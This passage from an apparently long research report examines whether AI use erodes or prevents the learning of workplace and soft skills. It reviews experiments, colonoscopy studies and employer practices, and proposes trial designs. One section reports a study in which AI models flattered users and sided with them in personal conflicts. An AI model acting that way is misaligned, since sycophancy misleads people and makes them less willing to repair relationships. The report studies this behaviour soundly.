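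This is missed learning rather than a loss of existing skill. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the developers with AI would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues distinguishes more clearly between learning less and losing skill, because they also tested people beforehand. Their 124 participants solved puzzles alone, practiced for 20 minutes, and then solved puzzles alone again. During practice, some could have AI reveal the position of one object in exchange for a small penalty. Between the two solo tests, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, and people with the lowest penalty for AI help improved by 1.32. Both groups improved, but the AI group seems to have learned less, although the difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

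*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people. An assistant running on GPT-5 helped about half of them with fractions or reading questions for several minutes and was then removed. In the better of the two fraction experiments, people who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%.

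The other fraction experiment found a bigger gap (57% and 74%), but it is less trustworthy. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

Some people seem to have stopped trying once they no longer had AI. In the reading experiment, people who had had AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels like more effort after AI has answered everything in seconds. A few minutes with AI can't make an adult forget how fractions work, so the result looks like a mixture of missed practice and lower persistence. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect might have been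 gone by the next morning.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from a study, published in 2025, of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians do worse without AI after using it.

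Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The margin of error on that six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place can't explain the fall.

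It is less clear that AI was the cause, since the researchers looked back at ordinary records and had no comparison group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the doctors may simply have been busier, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. More than half of those 1,382 must have used AI, and the patients who still had a colonoscopy without it may have differed from earlier patients.

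The decline was also steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised Budzyń and colleagues. Some of this would happen without AI, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to be closer to its average in the next three.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, and the researchers counted those in which the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres wide.

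| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The researchers had expected the doctors to keep some of the improvement, but the doctors seem to have neither learned from AI nor lost skill.

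This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors had also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it. Skill loss among experienced doctors is plausible but far from established.

AI may even help beginners learn colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, and concluded that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

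### When the next task has no AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three other researchers ran four experiments with about 3,500 people, using tasks much closer to office work, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Those who had to give up ChatGPT reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom.

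These are feelings about work, and someone can be bored by a performance review and still write a good one. In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers also report that ChatGPT made the reviews more helpful in tone and the emails warmer. Shen and Tamkin note that this improvement didn't carry over to the next task, which people did alone. So the experiments show neither skill loss nor much learning. But the second task was of a different kind, so people had little chance to reuse anything they had learned from the first.

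Boredom could still lead to skill loss. A manager who finds reviews tedious after writing one with ChatGPT has a reason to use it for the next one too, and might be out of practice after a few years. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

### Asking AI about a conflict

None of those experiments involved a disagreement with another person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to do about a conflict after discussing it with AI. They focused on sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

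The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

Next, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with AI in an eight-round live chat. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to a model that didn't. Afterwards, those with the agreeable model were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. In two other experiments, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The agreeable reply reduced their willingness to repair the relationship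 by 21% in one experiment and 28% in the other.

Among participants who had received agreeable replies, 50% also apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the others. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still rated these replies as better, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

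This is a real effect on how people handle conflict, but it concerns their willingness rather than their skill. Suppose the account manager asks AI about her argument with a client, and it assures her that the client was being unreasonable. She may then refuse to apologise, but if she changed her mind the next day, she could still do it as well as ever. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how tactful anyone's apology was, so their experiments don't show skill loss or missed learning.

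An HR director who hears only that she refused to apologise can't tell the difference. Some of the leaders in General Assembly's survey who said AI was degrading conflict resolution may have seen workers whom AI had convinced they were right. A course in conflict resolution wouldn't help those workers much, but an AI model that asked about the client's side might.

Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI but had no group without AI. The model that withheld approval may have made people more conciliatory than they would have been on their own, which would explain part of the gap. Without AI, the account manager might have complained to a friend at work, who might have taken her side just as readily. The human judgments in the Reddit test came from strangers, who had no friendship to protect, so they may not show how a friend would respond.

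### Whether the person or the AI does the hard part

People in the same experiment often used AI in very different ways, which seems to explain much of why some learned and others didn't. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted nearly all of those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
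|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

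The groups are tiny, but other experiments found the same pattern. In the better of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people who said they had mainly asked AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, how often people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved once the researchers had accounted for ability and effort, but the share of time they spent working on a puzzle before asking did.

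Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can increase learning overall. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI, and then tested them without AI immediately and a week later. Students with AI did better on both tests, though their lead was smaller after a week. The gains lasted for those who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which probably taught them more about the topic.

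These results suggest that AI gets in the way of learning when it does the part of a task that teaches the skill. People can sometimes still learn when AI does the writing. The two developers with the best scores had AI write their code, then asked questions about it until they understood it. The people in Lira's experiments who learned from an AI-written cover letter had just been taught what to look for in one.

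The hard part of writing a difficult email is usually working out what the client needs to hear, so an account manager who works that out herself and then has AI fix her grammar misses very little practice.

The main objection is that people chose how to use AI, and better learners may have chosen better ways. The fraction experiment shows some sign of this. Of the people offered AI, 12% said they hadn't used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Since neither group used AI, it can't have caused the difference. Those who turned it down were probably more determined, although they had done no better on a short test at the start.

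The evidence would be stronger if researchers decided which kind of help people got. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that did this, by Hamsa Bastani and others, with high school students practising maths. Students who practised with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed to work more like a tutor reduced the harm. So the difference doesn't seem to come only from the kind of person who asks for hints.

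Skill at using AI may matter too. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students spend three days teaching themselves how AI language models work, either with ChatGPT or with traditional resources such as books and videos. The ChatGPT group did better on average in a later exam. But students who were poor at questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers gained little, and some did worse than they would have with books.

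### What carries over to dealing with people

Writing a difficult email resembles the programming task in that the worker does it alone, AI can do all of it, and a newcomer can finish without learning anything. The risk of missed learning therefore probably applies to workplace writing, though perhaps less strongly. The developers without AI knew when they had made a mistake because the computer reported errors at once, whereas a client who finds an email cold may never mention it. A newcomer may therefore learn less from writing without AI than from programming without it, and so miss less by having AI do the writing.

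Conversation is further from anything these researchers tested. The doctors in Poland and Norway used AI that analysed the same screen they were watching, so they could have got used to looking less carefully. Few office workers get prompts from AI while a colleague is shouting, and they seem to spend about as much time in meetings as before. An experienced worker is therefore more likely to lose some of her skill at writing than at talking. That could change if AI suggestions about what to say become normal during live calls.

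The size of the effects is even less likely to carry over. A gap of 0.74 standard deviations after half an hour with an unfamiliar programming tool is no guide to how AI affects the skills of someone who has talked to people all her life and now has it write half her emails.

Direct evidence would come from testing workers' unaided speaking, writing or teamwork over several months of AI use. A search of research papers from 2026 found no study that did this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a reason, which is that companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone is learning, and experiments can measure learning only on a small scale.

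*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) comes a little closer, because it asked professional writers how much they work at keeping up their skills, including social skills. Those who saw AI as both a strong rival and a strong collaborator reported keeping up their social skills more. Others had let some skills go, including a technical writer who no longer kept up skills he considered low in value because AI tools now did his proofreading and fact-checking. These answers describe effort, and people who put in more effort may be no better at dealing with others.

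### A study that could settle the question

A large firm could answer much of this question by giving AI to a group of workers by lottery. For six months, half would have AI that can write their messages and advise them on dealing with colleagues and clients, and the other half would go without it. Before the lottery and again at the end, each worker would talk for ten minutes, without AI, to an actor playing an angry client or a colleague who feels cheated of credit. Raters would score each conversation without knowing who had AI or whether the recording came from before or after. Each worker would get a different scenario the second time, so that nobody could improve just by remembering the first.

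The number of workers depends on how small an effect the firm wants to be able to detect. A reasonable target is 0.2 standard deviations, the gap that Liu and colleagues found in their better fraction experiment. With a gap of that size, the average worker with AI would do worse than about 58% of the workers without it. The number needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

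The 2 is there because chance affects the average of both groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Halving the target gap to 0.1 would quadruple the required sample to 1,568 per group.

Some workers in the group without AI would use it anyway. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment on one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. If a quarter of the comparison group used AI as much as everyone else, a true gap of 0.2 would look like 0.15, and the firm would need about 700 people per group. Adjusting for scores from before the lottery would account for some of the differences between workers, so about 450 per group would be enough if workers' first and second scores had a correlation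 of 0.6. An experiment of that size is feasible, since Microsoft's experiment with Copilot included more than 7,000 workers.

The firm should run the lottery separately for experienced staff, who could lose skills, and new graduates, who could fail to learn them, with enough people in each group to give a clear answer. It could also give some workers AI that only asks questions and rehearses conversations with them, to test whether it matters if the worker or the AI does the hard part.

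Even a result of exactly zero would not rule out a small loss, because the margin of error with 392 people in each group would be about 0.14 standard deviations. Six months may also be too short for someone with ten years' experience to get noticeably worse.

The hardest part may be finding workers who don't already use AI. A firm where everyone does could instead use the lottery to choose half of them to write their own messages for six months. If their conversations improved compared with those of colleagues who kept using AI, it would suggest that AI had been holding their skills back. But if nothing changed, the firm couldn't tell whether AI had done no harm or six months was too short to undo the harm.

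## What employers do to protect soft skills, and whether it works

Few employers will run an experiment like that before deciding what to do about soft skills, and most don't seem to have decided yet. Only one in ten firms in BCG's survey of senior executives had a plan for dealing with skill erosion, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Jonathan Tabah of Gartner also said in November that few organisations have one.

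### Which skills to protect

Tabah told the Sydney conference that firms "must intentionally decide which skills can be allowed to atrophy", Human Resources Director reports. He wants HR leaders to start by working out with the heads of the business which skills' decline would do the most damage.

The main argument for letting some soft skills fade is that practice takes time. Tilo (2026), in *Is your organisation at risk of 'experience debt' from AI?*, describes a survey by the HR software company Dayforce of nearly 7,000 people in six countries. Half said their employers expect them to develop new skills on top of the same workload, and only 27% said they had enough working time to do so. An account manager who spends an hour a week writing routine payment reminders to stay good at it can't spend that hour on the phone with clients. If AI writes the reminders equally well and rarely fails,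 her firm loses little by letting that skill fade.

The case for keeping a skill is strongest where AI can't step in, such as on a phone call with an angry client. It is also strong where people care who did the work. An apology works partly by showing that someone took trouble over it, so a client who discovers that AI wrote it may become angrier, and a better AI model wouldn't solve that. Firms also have some reason to keep a skill when in doubt, since 73% of Dayforce's respondents said lost capabilities are harder to rebuild, although this is only their opinion.

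Choosing which tasks to give to AI is harder if easy tasks prepare people for difficult ones. Human Resources Director's *Skill decay* describes the usual arrangement, in which AI handles routine cases and people handle the exceptions, so the hardest work goes to employees who have had less chance to develop their judgement. A graduate who never writes a payment reminder may miss an early chance to learn how clients react to being chased, which an account manager with ten years' experience already knows. A firm might therefore let AI write the account manager's reminders but have the graduate write her own for the first year.

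Employers mostly prioritise thinking skills. In IBM's survey of heads of HR, 71% said the workforce's most essential skill was the ability to supervise, check and override AI. BCG's executives thought the skills fading fastest were problem framing, judgement, creative thinking and evaluating solutions. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* gives analysis, coding and problem-solving as examples of core skills that employees should keep exercising. A firm that adopted any of these priorities could protect its staff's reasoning but neglect conflict resolution.

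### Practice without AI

Gartner's main remedy is "productive friction", making employees do some things the harder way so that they keep practising. It suggests hands-on exercises, simulations and periodically doing a task without AI's usual help. Tabah says the aim isn't to slow AI adoption.

The experienced account manager could write her own difficult emails for one week every month. That might be enough to maintain a skill she already has, and she would soon notice if she had lost it. How often she would need to do this is a guess, because nobody has compared different amounts of practice.

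The same week would do less for the graduate, who may not be able to tell what is wrong with her emails. In Lira and colleagues' experiment, people who practised alone learned almost nothing. In June 2026, SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, recommended a fuller procedure in which HR defines the skill, employees practise it in their normal work, managers give feedback, employees try again, and HR measures whether they have improved. This depends on managers having time to give feedback, and Gartner found that only 56.9% of Australian employees get support from their manager.

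Simulations are most useful for events that are rare but important. A graduate might not face a furious client until a year into the job, and she needs to practise before then. AI role-play could provide that practice cheaply, but the trials that found benefits tested people straight afterwards, so they don't show whether the benefits last.

Periodic manual work also has a practical problem, which is that people used to AI find it hard to stop.

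### Two days at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes software for teams, is one of the few named employers to have published results from asking staff to work without AI. Its *AI Play/Pause Days* describes an experiment in which about 120 people used AI for as much of their work as they could on the first day, then did similar work without it on the second. Each team then discussed the two days.

On the day without AI, more than 80% felt the urge to "just ask AI", and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. If an employer simply tells people to write their own emails for a week, many of them will probably use AI anyway. Atlassian advises teams to write down their slips and treat them as useful information, which probably gets more honest reports than a ban would.

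People collaborated just as much on both days. That fits the Microsoft experiment, in which Copilot barely changed the time workers spent in meetings. But one day is too short for anyone's habits to change, and Atlassian also advises teams to keep their usual meetings where possible, which makes a difference less likely.

After the discussion, 92% of participants felt more confident about when not to use AI, and 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use it. Both figures are self-reported, and Atlassian, which sells an AI assistant called Rovo, benefits if teams feel comfortable with AI. Atlassian didn't test whether anyone became better at dealing with people.

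The exercise could still be an easy way to find out where to look for lost skills. For the discussion, Atlassian suggests asking where the day without AI felt hardest and whether that revealed any loss of skill. If a manager struggled to write a performance review that day, someone would have to read it to tell whether she had lost the ability or had only been slow and annoyed.

### Teaching AI and soft skills together

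In the statement that Lagonsin quotes, General Assembly's chief executive, Daniele Grassi, describes hands-on courses in which people practise critical thinking, judgement and collaboration "alongside AI usage" and get feedback as they go. His company sells training of this kind, and he gave no figures on how well it works.

In such a course, two colleagues might use AI to prepare for a dispute with a supplier, then close their laptops and argue their case to a trainer playing the supplier. They would learn to prepare with AI, as they probably would at work, but still have to handle the conversation themselves. One course also takes less time than two, which matters if only about a quarter of employees have enough time to learn.

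The design of a combined course matters a lot, though. If participants keep their laptops open, AI can supply the tactful phrases, and the trainer may praise participants for wording they didn't write. Talking and using AI can also compete for time. This seems to have happened at Gap Inc., where pairs who had to talk through their plan before Copilot drafted it wrote worse plans. A combined course that is too short could easily end up teaching mostly AI, since that part produces something to show at the end.

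Microsoft has also worked on training people to hold conversations, and *AI in L&D 2025* (Taylor and Vinauskaite, 2025) includes a case study of the company called "Scaling conversational skills". A case study can show other employers how to run a programme, but they would need a comparison group to know whether it made people better at talking to each other.

### Building expertise on purpose

A study announced in RedThread Research's *Learning and Development Leaders Are Using AI to Rebuild Their Function* (2026) found that training leaders are "deliberately building" the expertise AI may erode. Tilo reports that these leaders are also extending learning into the tools and relationships employees already have. The idea is that people used to pick up expertise by doing their work, so once AI does that work, a firm has to plan how they will gain that expertise.

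Employers could protect soft skills by keeping some tasks for junior staff even though AI could do them faster. SHRM calls these developmental tasks, and its chief knowledge officer, Alex Alonso, warned firms against a situation where "we remove the practice but still expect the capability". For example, a firm could have every graduate make the first phone call to an unhappy client while an experienced colleague listens, and the two could then discuss it for five minutes. Gartner's advice to retain senior staff and encourage peer learning would help, because this kind of practice needs experienced colleagues to listen to the calls.

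This is the most promising of the measures for missed learning. It gives newcomers practice and feedback, and it restores some of the contact with colleagues that they lose when they ask AI their questions. It also takes more staff time than the others because it involves two people, and the client may get a clumsier call. The BCG Henderson Institute calls de-skilling "a system design problem", and a rule about who makes the first call changes the system. If employers only tell graduates to rely less on AI, each graduate has to resist the faster option alone.

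RedThread's study is based on what training leaders told it, so it shows what they are trying but not whether employees gain anything. In its most specific example, the global head of learning whose colleagues were designing courses with AI concluded that guidelines wouldn't be enough to keep those courses good. Her team is now making an AI agent that people outside L&D can use to design courses. It includes steps for defining the outcome and measuring it. A sales manager who wanted a course on difficult clients, for example, would have to decide what her staff should do differently afterwards, which many courses never specify.

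### Training plans and budgets

General Assembly's respondents expect more of nearly every kind of training. 59% foresee more demand for soft skills training and 57% for role-specific AI training, while 56% expect to expand personalised learning, 55% expect more hands-on training and 52% expect more training based on particular jobs. These shares are too close together to show what firms will put first. "Hands-on" training could mean trying out AI tools, so the 55% can't be counted as support for practising difficult conversations.

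Budget increases may depend on how well L&D leaders can connect training to the business. Among respondents who said their learning strategy fully matched documented business priorities, 23% expected a significant budget increase, compared with 11% of the others. Lagonsin reports the same pattern among respondents who plan future skills with other department heads and those who help shape business strategy.

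The 12-point gap is probably too large to be chance. If only 100 of the 510 respondents were in the first group, the margin of error would be about 9 points, assuming a random sample. But a growing company may have both a careful strategy and money to spend. If so, a struggling company wouldn't get a bigger budget by writing a better strategy. Even in the better-placed group, 77% didn't expect a significant increase.

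This could put soft skills at a disadvantage, because a course on a new AI sales tool is easier to link to revenue than training that helps colleagues disagree more calmly.

### What firms count as success

Asked for their top three measures of success, 47% of respondents included business outcomes such as revenue growth or profit, and 36% included course completions, so at least 17% named neither. Counting completions can't help the 26% who find it hard to tell whether people who finished an AI course are competent.

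Course completion rates don't show whether employees' soft skills are eroding or recovering. If 900 of a firm's 1,000 employees finish a course on handling complaints, the completion rate is 90% whether they become more tactful, learn nothing, or get worse. If 950 finish the next year, the firm will report progress even if its staff are ruder than before. A firm that did fix the problem wouldn't know from these rates which of its measures to keep paying for.

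Profit is a better goal, but it is not a much better test of soft skills. It also depends on prices, competitors and the economy, and it can be slow to reflect a mistake, since a client upset by a badly handled argument may not leave until the contract ends. Customer satisfaction, which SHRM recommends tracking, measures soft skills more directly. But if AI writes the emails, high satisfaction may only reflect the quality of the AI's writing.

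SHRM also recommends measuring the skills employees can demonstrate, and Grassi wants firms to measure changes in behaviour. Sandle (2026), in *Is the university degree losing its value?*, points out that completion statistics are much easier to get than such evidence, which is probably why so many firms still use them.

Some firms may start testing people without AI for other reasons. Gartner predicts that declining critical thinking will lead half of all organisations to require AI-free skills assessments, according to the software company Larridin. Gartner also predicts that 75% of hiring processes will test or certify people's skill with AI by 2027. Neither test would measure soft skills well unless it included another person.

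### A yearly conversation without AI

A firm could measure soft skills fairly cheaply by rating a sample of conversations once a year. It would pick 100 employees at random and have each talk for ten minutes, without AI, to someone playing an upset client or colleague. Two raters would score a recording of each conversation on specific behaviours, such as whether the employee asked what had gone wrong before offering a solution.

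If each conversation takes the employee and the actor half an hour each, and each rater ten minutes, the total is about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks for one person. The same 100 people would return a year later. Half would face the client in the first round and the colleague in the second, and the other half would do the reverse, so that a harder scenario couldn't be mistaken for a decline in skills.

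The raters should score the old recordings again, mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they might judge this year's conversations more harshly because they remember last year's as better than they were. Rescoring would add about 33 hours.

If people's scores in the two years have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error on the average change, in standard deviations, is

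1.96 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 100) ≈ 0.18

The firm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.25 standard deviations, which would move the average employee to the previous year's 40th percentile. It could easily miss a smaller fall in one year, but a steady decline would show up after two or three years.

To check for missed learning, the firm should also rate each year's graduates after their first 12 months and compare them with earlier graduates at the same stage. With 50 graduates a year, the margin of error in comparing two years would be about 0.39 standard deviations, so the firm could reliably detect only a large difference.

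The scores shouldn't affect anyone's pay or promotion, or employees will rehearse for the test and their scores will reflect that practice instead of their everyday skill. A fall in scores wouldn't prove that AI caused it. But the firm could use the same conversations to test a remedy, for example by randomly choosing some employees to write their own emails for one week a month. It would need more than 100 people, because with 50 in each group it could miss any benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation.
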